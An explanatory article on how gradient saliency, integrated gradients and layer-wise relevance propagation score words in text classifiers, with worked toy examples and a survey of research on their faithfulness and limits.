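# Gradient saliency and layer-wise relevance propagation for text classifiers: how they score words, and what the scores leave out

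## How a text classifier reaches a decision, and what a word score is

Gradient saliency and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are methods for explaining the output of a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into fixed classes, for example film reviews into positive and negative, or forum posts into topics. For a single text, each method gives every word a score, a number that represents the word's part in the result. Gradient saliency measures how steeply the output changes when the numbers that represent a word change slightly. LRP divides the output itself among the words. Both methods work on a trained classifier without altering it, and both need access to its internal weights.

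Gradient saliency and layer-wise relevance propagation exist because a neural network outputs an answer without an explanation. The network computes that answer through a long series of multiplications and additions, and a reader can't interpret a single weight on its own.

### From words to class scores

A neural network computes with numbers, so to classify a four-word review such as "Thrilling start, dull ending", it first replaces each word with a list of numbers, called the word's embedding. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) describe the usual arrangement in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*. A table holds one column of numbers for each word in the vocabulary, and the classifier copies the columns for the words in the text and places them side by side in reading order. Their table for film reviews covered 29,493 words with ten numbers each, and training adjusted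 those numbers along with the rest of the network.

In *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) instead used ready-made embeddings of 300 numbers per word. These came from word2vec, a program that learns embeddings from unlabelled text by predicting a word from its neighbours. Related words get similar embeddings this way, so the network could count "weightlessness" towards the topic of space even though the word never occurred in its training texts.

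At 300 numbers per word, the four-word review becomes 1,200 input numbers. The next step depends on the type of network. The network in Arras and colleagues is convolutional, meaning it slides small filters along the text. Each filter covers two neighbouring words, so it has three positions on this review ("thrilling start", "start dull" and "dull ending"). At each position, the filter multiplies each of the 600 numbers it covers by its own weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The network has 800 filters and keeps only the largest of the three results for each.

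A final layer computes one weighted sum of the remaining 800 numbers for each class. These sums are the class scores, or logits. The network had one class for each of twenty internet newsgroups and classified 80.19% of the test posts correctly. A review classifier may need only two classes. Recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, and transformers, which relate all its words to one another, have different middle layers, but they also begin with embeddings and end with class scores.

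### A toy classifier

A much smaller classifier is enough to show how the two methods work and where they part. It knows two words, and each embedding is a single number: "thrilling" has the value 2 and "dull" the value 1. Two hidden units, the intermediate numbers of the network, combine them, and the final layer weights the units by 3 and −1:

- h1 = ReLU(thrilling − dull) = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1
- h2 = ReLU(dull) = ReLU(1) = 1
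- positive class score = 3·h1 − h2 = 3 − 1 = 2

"Dull" enters the calculation twice, through both hidden units, while "thrilling" enters only through h1.

### Class scores and probabilities

A class score can be any number, positive or negative, and a 2 means little until one knows the scores of the other classes. Classifiers therefore pass the scores through the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

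probability of a class = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

In the toy example, the positive class has a score of 2. If the negative class has a score of 0, the positive class gets a probability of exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) = 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88. If the negative class has a score of 3 instead, the positive class's probability falls to 0.27, even though its own score is still 2. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Here, the confidence is 0.88 for "positive" in the first case and 0.73 for "negative" in the second. We can't tell from the confidence alone whether it matches the share of correct predictions (calibration), or whether doubt comes from an ambiguous text or from gaps in what the model has learned.

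An explanation method has to start from one of these quantities, usually the class score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, adopts this convention. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives an early argument for it. The probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, so anyone interested in the class itself should look at its score. The paper makes this argument about a related technique, which generates an image that maximises a class's score, but it uses the same score for its saliency maps.

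This choice has a drawback, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that adding the same function of the input to every class score leaves every probability unchanged but can arbitrarily change how each score depends on the input. In the toy example, adding 5 × dull to both scores raises the positive score to 7 and the negative score to 5. The probability is still 0.88, but the positive score now depends on "dull" quite differently. The paper concludes that the gradients of individual class scores are "meaningless on their own". *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) makes the related point that two training runs could produce networks that behave identically around a given input but have very different class-score gradients.

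This seems a serious objection to using an explanation of one class's score to explain why that class beat another. The objection is weaker if the explanation is only meant to describe how this particular network arrived at this particular score. Explaining the difference between the two class scores would avoid the problem, since anything added to both scores cancels out.

### Word relevance, target class and heatmap

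A classifier gives each class its own score, and each score can be explained separately. In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) call the class whose score they explain the target class. It need not be the class the model predicts. Their deletion experiments used each document's true class, even when the network had misclassified the document, and another experiment used the predicted class. A word's relevance depends on the target class, so the same word in a post may count for "space" and against "medicine".

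*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) treats positive relevance in LRP as evidence for the target class and negative relevance as evidence against it. Sensitivity analysis, the form of gradient saliency that squares its derivatives, produces no negative scores, so a high score shows that a word is influential but not whether it counts for or against the class.

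Both methods score each number in a word's embedding, so a word with 300 embedding dimensions first receives 300 scores, which have to be pooled to give one score for the word. Arras and colleagues add up the scores for LRP and the squared derivatives for sensitivity analysis. Denil and colleagues multiply each derivative by the matching embedding value, add the products and take the absolute value of the total. For images, Simonyan and colleagues keep only the largest magnitude across a pixel's three colour channels. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) leaves the dimensions unpooled for its sentiment examples and shows them in a grid with one row per word and one cell per dimension.

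The choice of pooling method can change which word scores highest. Suppose "start" has the dimension scores 3 and −3, and "ending" has 1 and 1. Adding the scores gives 0 for "start" and 2 for "ending", while keeping the largest magnitude gives 3 for "start" and 1 for "ending". In the toy classifier, each word has a single dimension, so no pooling is needed.

Word scores are usually shown as a heatmap, with each word of the text coloured by its relevance. Arras and colleagues use red for positive relevance and blue for negative, and scale the colours so that the word with the strongest relevance in each document has full colour. This scaling makes every heatmap legible but removes the absolute size of the scores. For example, a two-word text with relevances of 5 and 1 looks the same as one with relevances of 0.05 and 0.01.

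### Faithful and convincing explanations

A heatmap can look convincing without showing how the model reached its prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did to reach its prediction. They found that many papers conflated the two. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People who used it would make better decisions, because the sensible-looking heatmaps would accompany the correct answers, but none of the heatmaps would be based on the classifier's computation.

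Arras and colleagues provide an example of the opposite case, an explanation that is faithful but unconvincing. They also trained a linear classifier that works from weighted word counts. Its heatmaps gave high relevance to words like "the" and "is", and its list of top words for the space newsgroup included the name "henry". For this reason, they judge it less comprehensible than their network. But a linear classifier's score is a sum with one term per word, plus a constant, so the relevances show almost directly how the classifier calculated its score. Of the 201 occurrences of "henry" in the training posts, 79.1% were in the space newsgroup. The odd-looking heatmap was a good description of a classifier that had learned an accidental pattern in its data, and such patterns are arguably what an explanation should most reveal.

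Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others. This claim can be tested by removing the supposedly important words and checking whether the output changes, which is the idea behind the word-deletion test. The test assumes that words contribute independently of one another, an assumption they report without endorsing.

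They also describe a stricter standard from the literature, by which a method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently although the models make the same decisions. Explanations of class scores fail it, because adding the same function to every score changes no predictions. LRP fails along with the gradient methods, since its relevances are meant to add up to the class score, which would go from 2 to 7 in the toy example. How much this matters depends on whether two networks with the same outputs must have reached them in the same way, and it is far from obvious that they must. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail some strict test, and ask instead for degrees of faithfulness, measured for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Sarpong and Commey take a compatible view based on mathematics, that every such method rests on assumptions, which should be stated with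 the heatmap.

### Origins

Researchers used derivatives of a network's output with respect to its inputs for other purposes well before they used them to score words. Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek (1995), in *Use of some sensitivity criteria for choosing networks with good generalization ability*, summed squared derivatives over a whole training set as one of several indices for choosing, from 50 trained networks, those likely to do well on new data. Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995), in *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*, mapped which parts of a brain scan mattered to a network that predicted how often a person's eyes were moving. They defined an input's saliency as the change in training error when it is removed, and used derivatives to approximate that change. Their maps also described a network's behaviour over all its training examples.

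Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, explained the decision for a single data point by taking the gradient of the class probability at that point. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to large image networks, using the class score instead of the probability. Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014) applied it to text in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, where they used it to pick out the important sentences of film reviews. They swapped the predicted label for its opposite, then took the gradient of the training loss, the error measure that training reduces. In a follow-up paper, Denil and colleagues kept at most a fifth of each review's sentences. A separate classifier judged 82.84% of these shortened reviews correctly, compared with 83.04% for full reviews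 and 73.20% for randomly chosen sentences. Li and colleagues then used first derivatives to study how recurrent networks handle sentences such as "I hate the movie".

Bach and colleagues published LRP for images in July 2015. In 2016, Arras and several of LRP's developers extended it to text and made a first comparison of LRP and sensitivity analysis, using the same convolutional network and newsgroup posts for both.

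## Gradient saliency: scoring words by how steeply the output changes

Gradient saliency starts from the derivative, the rate at which the class score changes when one input number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In the toy classifier, raising "thrilling" from 2 to 2.01 raises h1 by 0.01 and the positive class score by 0.03, so the derivative for "thrilling" is 3. Raising "dull" from 1 to 1.01 lowers the score by 0.03 through h1 and by another 0.01 through h2, so its derivative is −4. The list of all derivatives, here (3, −4), is the gradient. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, however many words the text has.

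### Sensitivity analysis

As a formula, sensitivity analysis gives each word this score:

word relevance = sum over the word's dimensions of (derivative of the class score)²

In the toy classifier, "thrilling" scores 3² = 9 and "dull" scores (−4)² = 16. "Dull" ranks first, but its score doesn't show that the word is evidence against the positive class.

The two word scores add up to 25, the squared norm (squared length) of the gradient, while the class score is 2. Arras and colleagues point out that the squared norm is not directly related to the amount of evidence for the class. In the toy classifier, for example, raising the value of "thrilling" from 2 to 5 would raise the positive class score to 11, but the derivatives would still be 3 and −4, so the word scores would still be 9 and 16.

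Arras and colleagues show the effect of losing the sign in a newsgroup post about space that contains the word "ride". When the target class was not motorcycles, LRP gave "ride" a strongly negative score, while sensitivity analysis highlighted it mildly, in the same colour as words that supported the class.

### Gradient times input

Gradient times input keeps the sign. It pools the derivatives as Denil and colleagues did, but without taking the absolute value at the end:

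word relevance = sum over the word's dimensions of (derivative × embedding value)

"Thrilling" now gets 3 × 2 = +6 and "dull" gets −4 × 1 = −4. The scores add up to the positive class score of 2 because the toy classifier has only ReLU units and adds no constants. If its final layer added a constant of 1, the class score would be 3, but the word scores would still add up to 2. In simple networks like this one, gradient times input also gives the same scores as the basic form of LRP.

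For a linear classifier, gradient times input is each weight multiplied by its input, which people already inspect when they debug such models. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) tests whether it also works on recurrent networks when the right answer is known, using 50 tiny LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, which use gates to control what information they keep) trained to subtract one number in a sequence from another. The gradient-times-input scores had a correlation of about 0.98 with the first number and −0.99 with the second, so they recovered both the sizes and the signs. Squared derivatives did so poorly that the paper leaves them out of its results for this task. The task is easy, though, because the correct output is a linear function of the two numbers, and the paper treats it as a minimum requirement.

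### Saturation and integrated gradients

A derivative describes the slope at one point only. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show what this can miss with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so sensitivity analysis and gradient times input both give the input a score of 0, even though only the input could have raised the output from 0 to 1. This problem is called saturation. Something similar could happen in a review so full of praise that no single word changes the classifier's output any more.

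Their remedy, integrated gradients, measures the slope along a whole path. It needs a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, averages the derivative along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the output being explained, i indexes the input numbers, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. Multiplying the average derivative, 0.5, by the distance from the baseline, 2, gives the input a score of 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

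The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over steps, each of which needs its own gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of F(x) − F(x′), and they advise users to check the total and add steps if it isn't close enough.

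They tried the method on a convolutional network that sorted questions by the type of answer they called for. The phrase "how many" scored highly for a numeric answer, as it should, but the name "charles" scored highly for a yes/no answer, an accidental pattern like "henry" in the space newsgroup.

Sundararajan and colleagues also justified the straight path by proving that, among methods that integrate along a single path, only the straight one always gives equal scores to two inputs that play interchangeable roles and have equal values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to Sundararajan and colleagues' uniqueness claims. It also gives four sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. These results do not determine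 which baseline to use.

### The choice of baseline

The baseline matters a great deal even in the toy classifier. Suppose the baseline replaces both words with the same placeholder, as is common for text, and the placeholder's embedding is 0, 1 or 2. Integrated gradients then gives these scores for the positive class:

| Placeholder value | "Thrilling" | "Dull" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6 | −4 | 2 |
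| 1 | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | +4 | 4 |

Every row is computed correctly, and every total equals the class score minus the score at the baseline. With a placeholder of 2, "dull" gets a positive score because lowering the value from 2 to the word's actual value of 1 raises the class score. Single-number embeddings exaggerate the problem, but a heatmap of a real text doesn't show its baseline either.

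Sundararajan and colleagues used an embedding of all zeros as the baseline for text. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents complete unimportance. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no discernible pattern in one model's integrated gradients and suggested that the zero baseline was the cause.

The main alternatives are two special tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The padding token fills short texts up to a fixed length. The mask token marks a gap that transformer models such as BERT learn to fill during training. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues for the mask token because the padding embedding is untrained and could happen to lie close to a meaningful word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also prefers the mask token, but suggests that training may have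 changed the padding embedding, which is nearly the opposite reason. Its measurements are more persuasive than either explanation. For a baseline of 100 tokens, the model's output was 0.07 with mask tokens and 1.12 with padding. An output near zero is convenient because the word scores then add up to roughly the prediction. For a single token, however, the output was 1.36 with the mask token and 1.40 with padding, so the mask token was hardly more neutral on very short texts.

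### Recurrent networks and vanishing gradients

Li and colleagues used first derivatives, without squaring them or multiplying them by the input, to study three sentiment classifiers: a simple recurrent network, an LSTM, and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions. They trained the networks on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has 11,855 sentences with sentiment labels for each sentence and its phrases. The networks told positive from negative sentences with 85.0%, 87.0% and 87.8% accuracy, respectively. Li and colleagues approximated the class score near the given text by a linear function and took the absolute value of the derivative with respect to each embedding dimension as that dimension's saliency.

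In "I hate the movie", "hate" had high saliency in all three networks, and the other words had almost none in the bidirectional LSTM. "Hate" still stood out in "I hate the movie that I saw last night", although seven words followed it.

In the third example, however, "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simple recurrent network had high saliency only on the second clause. Yet it correctly classified the sentence as very negative, and when Li and colleagues gave it "though the plot is interesting" alone, it confidently classified that as positive. So the first clause must have decided the result, and the saliency map missed it. The method is simple because it treats the network as linear around one text, and Li and colleagues concluded that this first-derivative approximation may be too rough for highly nonlinear cases.

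Longer sequences bring a more systematic problem. A recurrent network passes information from word to word, so the derivative for an early word contains one factor for every later step. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked this out for LSTMs. Once the terms that shrink fastest have died away, each factor is approximately

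output gate × (1 − tanh²(memory)) × forget gate

The forget gate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of its memory the network keeps at each step. The other two terms can't exceed 1 either, so the product shrinks as the sequence grows. If every factor were 0.8, a word ten steps from the end would keep about 11% of its saliency, and one fifty steps away would keep about 0.001%.

Ismail and colleagues tested this on artificial sequences of 100 steps, which were random noise except for one block of raised or lowered values that determined the class. They measured the overlap between the saliency map and the block on a scale from 0 to 1. When the block came early, the overlap was 0.000, but the LSTM's accuracy was only 53.4%, close to guessing, so it had learned little that a saliency map could show. When the block was in the middle, the overlap was still 0.000, even though the LSTM was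 right 98.6% of the time and so must have used the block. When the block came at the end, the overlap was only 0.019.

They added an attention mechanism that gives every step a more direct route to the output, which raised the overlap for the middle block to 0.124. Because this changes the network, it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing LSTM. The sequences were numerical rather than text, and the examples from Li and colleagues suggest that saliency can persist across a short sentence. For a long review, though, it seems unwise to read low saliency in the opening lines as a sign that they didn't matter.

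### When gradient methods disagree

Gradient methods can score the same text very differently. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film review whose input to BERT included the word "eastwood". Of four explanation methods, gradient size gave "eastwood" the highest score of any word, gradient times input gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in between. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

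To test which methods could be trusted, Bastings and colleagues added invented tokens to some of the training texts and let these tokens determine the label. Models trained on the modified data scored close to 100% on new texts containing the tokens, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The first group must therefore have relied on the tokens, so a good explanation should rank them at the top.

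With a single planted token in online comments labelled for toxicity, the results were:

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 99% | 37% |
| Gradient times input | 41% | 100% |

The figures are the share of comments in which the planted token ranked first. The size of the gradient is the square root of the sensitivity analysis score, so it ranks words in the same order. Bastings and colleagues suspect that the gradient's size works well on BERT because BERT has residual connections, which carry information past each layer and may make the gradient less noisy. How they pooled the derivatives over a word's dimensions mattered just as much. When they averaged the signed derivatives, positive and negative values cancelled, and the 99% for BERT fell to 41%.

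Integrated gradients did not solve the problem on BERT. In long film reviews with a single planted token, it ranked that token first in 99% of texts with a mask baseline, 59% with a zero baseline and 28% with a padding baseline. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

These results support sensitivity analysis only for finding suspicious tokens. That task requires knowing which tokens are influential but not, at first, whether they count for or against the label. The results come from a single training run per model and from tokens that decide the label outright, which ordinary words rarely do. Even so, they make it hard to recommend any one gradient method for text classifiers in general, since the best method for BERT did badly on LSTMs and vice versa.

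### Manipulated gradients

A developer can also deliberately make gradient explanations misleading. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) altered BERT-based models so that their gradients pointed to irrelevant words. The altered models still gave the same answer as the originals 99% of the time on sentiment and 98% of the time on judging how two sentences relate logically.

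In the sentiment task, the researchers made the gradients favour stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"). The share of sentences in which a stop word had the highest gradient score rose from 13.9% to 97.2%, while accuracy fell from 92.7% to 92.2%. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over several noisy copies of the input, gave stop words the highest score nearly as often. In another test, a classifier that sorted biographies into surgeons and physicians had learned a strong gender bias. The manipulation cut the average gradient score of gender pronouns from 0.017 to 0.006, so an auditor who relied on gradients could have missed the bias.

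Integrated gradients resisted manipulation much better. A stop word ranked first in 10.0% of sentences both before and after the basic manipulation, although a stronger version raised this to 46.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute this resistance to integrated gradients giving the same scores to any two models with identical outputs. This can't be the full explanation, because plain gradients have the same property. A more likely reason is that integrated gradients scores must add up to an actual difference in output, and steep local slopes that hardly change the output tend to cancel out along the path.

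Several defences exist, but none is complete. Wang and colleagues suggest that further training might remove the manipulation, but it would also change the model, so an auditor couldn't tell which change had altered the explanation. They recommend using several methods that are as different as possible, including ones that alter the text and observe the output. Those methods don't use gradients, so misleading gradients don't affect them, though other researchers have found separate ways to fool them. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues derived limits on how far explanations can be manipulated. They also made networks more resistant by keeping their weights small, smoothing their activation functions and reducing their curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. These measures help developers who want reliable explanations,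 but an auditor can't count on them when the finished model comes from a developer with something to hide.

Someone debugging their own classifier has little reason to worry about deliberate manipulation, but the classifier's good accuracy is still no evidence that a gradient heatmap is meaningful.

### Gradient methods on language models in 2025 and 2026

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) describes integrated gradients as widely used and notes that applied researchers often use the Captum software toolkit to run gradient methods. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) applies integrated gradients to a text classifier built on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and considers zero, mask, padding and average embeddings as baselines.

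Most current language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate text one token at a time. They compute a logit for every possible next token, and a gradient method can explain one of these logits in the same way as a class score. If a user asks such a model to label a review "positive" or "negative", the logit of the chosen label serves as the class score.

Researchers studying these models now often use gradient methods as baselines for new methods. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compares its method with plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in tasks that include film-review sentiment. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes gradient times input in tests on six language models, but with only seven prompts. *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that integrated gradients on a hate-speech dataset identified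 a narrow set of toxic keywords and missed words whose importance depended on context, though masking those keywords still reduced accuracy sharply. Each of these papers proposes a rival method, so their comparisons deserve some caution.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduces Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention weights, the numbers that set how much a transformer draws on each earlier token. The paper also identifies a flaw in some existing faithfulness tests, where a word's score sets the probability that the word stays in the text. A method that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the text, and this alone can make it look more faithful.

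Scoring is also harder when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the prompt affects the answer partly through that reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links the scores across the generated steps. With Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, this improved faithfulness in all 40 tests on two datasets, by 11% on average.

Choosing a baseline for integrated gradients is harder for autoregressive models than for BERT. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token as the baseline because that token appeared very often during its model's training. Ordinary autoregressive models have no mask token, and they aren't trained to treat a zero embedding or padding as missing information.

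## Layer-wise relevance propagation in convolutional and recurrent networks

LRP divides the class score among the words. After the usual forward pass, it runs a backward pass that distributes the score one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. Each neuron (a unit that holds one of the network's intermediate numbers) gets a share of the score, called its relevance. Like gradient saliency, LRP needs only one pass in each direction.

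### The backward pass

LRP works in four steps:

1. Give the target class a relevance equal to its class score, and give every other class zero.
2. Split each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed to its value.
3. Add up the shares that each lower neuron receives, and repeat the split until the relevance reaches the embeddings.
4. Add up the relevance of all the embedding dimensions of each word.

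In the basic rule for the second step, neuron j passes this share of its relevance Rⱼ down to neuron i:

share for i = (zᵢ × wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢ is the value of the lower neuron, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to the upper neuron, and zⱼ is the upper neuron's total input.

In the toy classifier, the positive class score of 2 is the sum of 3 from h1 and −1 from h2, so h1 receives (3 / 2) × 2 = +3 and h2 receives (−1 / 2) × 2 = −1. The value of h1 is 1, made up of 2 from "thrilling" and −1 from "dull", so it passes (2 / 1) × 3 = +6 to "thrilling" and (−1 / 1) × 3 = −3 to "dull". Unit h2 depends only on "dull", so it passes its whole −1 to that word, for a total of −3 − 1 = −4.

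| Layer | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Class score | +2 | 2 |
| Hidden units | h1: +3, h2: −1 | 2 |
| Words | "thrilling": +6, "dull": −4 | 2 |

A ReLU passes its relevance unchanged to its input. If its output is zero, it contributed nothing to the layer above, so it receives no relevance. LRP can therefore miss part of a word's effect. Suppose "dull" had the value 3 instead of 1. Then h1 would be zero, h2 would be 3 and the class score would be −3. LRP would give "dull" a relevance of −3, but setting "dull" to zero would raise the score from −3 to 6, a change of 9. LRP misses the other 6 points because they come from "dull" making h1 zero.

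Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, make the general point that a ReLU can carry information even when it outputs zero. Their alternative, DeepLIFT, compares each neuron's value with its value for a reference input. With a suitable reference it would recover the missing 6 points, but the user has to choose that reference, much as they choose the baseline in integrated gradients.

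### Conservation

Relevance adds up to 2 at every layer of the toy classifier. Bach and colleagues define LRP by this property, called conservation, rather than by a single formula. Any rule qualifies if each neuron passes down exactly as much relevance as it receives, so that the total stays the same from layer to layer. Conservation also means that word scores are measured in points of class score, so the +6 for "thrilling" is six points.

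But conservation alone doesn't make an explanation sensible, as Bach and colleagues show with a linear classifier. They divide its score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. If two words contribute +6 and −4 to a score of 2, this rule gives them 1.2 and 0.8. The total is right, but the second word now appears to support the class. The proportional rule avoids this mistake by keeping the signs, which conservation doesn't require.

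### Small denominators and constants

The proportional rule divides by zⱼ, which can be close to zero when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The shares can then become very large. The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to keep the denominator away from zero:

share for i = zᵢ × wᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

For example, if "thrilling" had the value 1.01, h1 would be only 0.01 and its relevance 0.03. The proportional rule would multiply that relevance by 101 for "thrilling" and by −100 for "dull", giving +3.03 and −3. Using ε = 0.01 at this unit doubles the denominator, which halves the two shares to about +1.52 and −1.5. The total that h1 passes on also halves, from 0.03 to 0.015, because the stabiliser absorbs the rest.

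Researchers have used quite different values of ε. Arras and colleagues used 0.01 for their newsgroup network. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, used 0.001 for an LSTM. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses 0.1 and notes that this relatively large value damps the relevance passing through weakly active neurons, which gives smoother results. The effect of a very large ε also depends on the exact formula. In Bach and colleagues' version, it absorbs all the relevance. The newsgroup version redistributes the stabiliser's part equally among the lower neurons, so the relevance is spread evenly instead.

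Most networks also add constants, called biases, to their sums. Biases contribute to the class score but don't come from any word. LRP can leave each bias its share of the score, in which case the word scores no longer add up to the class score, or it can divide that share equally among the lower neurons, which restores conservation.

Suppose the toy classifier adds a constant 1 to its positive class score, making it 3. If the constant absorbs its share of the relevance, the words still get +6 and −4, which add up to 2. If LRP conserves the total instead, each hidden unit receives an extra 0.5, and the words get +7 and −4. "Thrilling" then gains a point from a constant that would be the same for any text. Absorbing the constant therefore seems more faithful here, even though the word scores no longer add up to the class score. Arras, Montavon and colleagues also absorbed the constants, because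 this did slightly better in their word-deletion test.

### LRP in a convolutional network

The newsgroup network uses max-pooling, which keeps only the largest result of each two-word filter. Arras and colleagues send relevance back through this step with a winner-take-all rule, which gives all of the filter's relevance to the position with the largest result and none to the others.

On the review "Thrilling start, dull ending", one filter might produce 0.2 for "thrilling start", 0 for "start dull" and 1.5 for "dull ending". All its relevance goes to "dull ending", the pair with the highest result. The epsilon rule then divides this relevance among the two words' 600 embedding numbers. Adding up the shares of a word's 300 numbers gives the filter's contribution to that word's score, and summing the contributions of all 800 filters gives the full score. A word in the middle of a text can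 receive relevance both as the first word of one pair and as the second word of another.

Each filter can assign relevance to only two words in a text, even in a post of 400 words. Arras and colleagues credit max-pooling for heatmaps that highlight a few meaningful words and leave most of the text blank, unlike those of their linear classifier. This makes the heatmaps easier to read, but the network might still use a blank word if the highlighted ones were removed. If another pair of words had scored 1.49 on the same filter, it would have received no relevance, although its score would almost fully replace that of "dull ending" if someone deleted that phrase. A heatmap could therefore highlight only one of two identical complaints in a review.

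### When LRP equals gradient times input

A linear classifier has a single layer, so LRP takes only one step. Each word's relevance is its weight times its input value, plus a share of the constant if the relevances must sum to the classifier's score. Horn, Arras and colleagues used this method to find the words that characterise a class of documents, adding up each word's relevance over all documents in the class (*Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words*, 2017). They explain that ranking words by weight alone could mislead, because a word with a large weight may occur in very few documents.

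The toy classifier is nonlinear, but while both hidden units are active, its positive class score is exactly 3 × thrilling − 4 × dull. The weights 3 and −4 are also the derivatives that gradient saliency uses, so weight times input equals gradient times input. Both give +6 for "thrilling" and −4 for "dull".

Shrikumar and colleagues showed that the same holds for deeper networks, because the denominators cancel. Along the path from "thrilling" through h1 to the class score, LRP calculates:

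(2 × 1 / 1) × (1 × 3 / 2) × 2 = 2 × 1 × 3 = 6

The value of h1 (1) and the class score (2) each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel. This leaves the input value times the weights along the path, and the product of those weights is the path's part of the derivative. A ReLU has a slope of 1 when active and 0 when inactive, which matches how LRP treats it. Max-pooling passes both gradients and relevance only to the largest input.

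These scores also add up to the class score if the network has no constants. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves this from the fact that multiplying every input of such a network by the same positive number multiplies the output by that number. In the toy classifier, doubling the word values to 4 and 2 doubles the score to 4. In a network with constants, the scores still match gradient times input as long as the constants receive their share of the class score. The match breaks if the word scores have to add up to the full class score, as the +7 for "thrilling" shows.

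A non-zero ε also makes LRP differ from gradient times input. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows that a non-zero ε replaces the ReLU's slope of 1 with a smaller factor, and argues that this is useful because gradient times input is noisy in deep networks. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view and recommends setting ε to zero, because ε is a somewhat arbitrary value that can add noise or damp the explanation. The result can then be computed as gradient times input, which needs no denominators. The first paper is about image networks and the second about language models, so both could be right.

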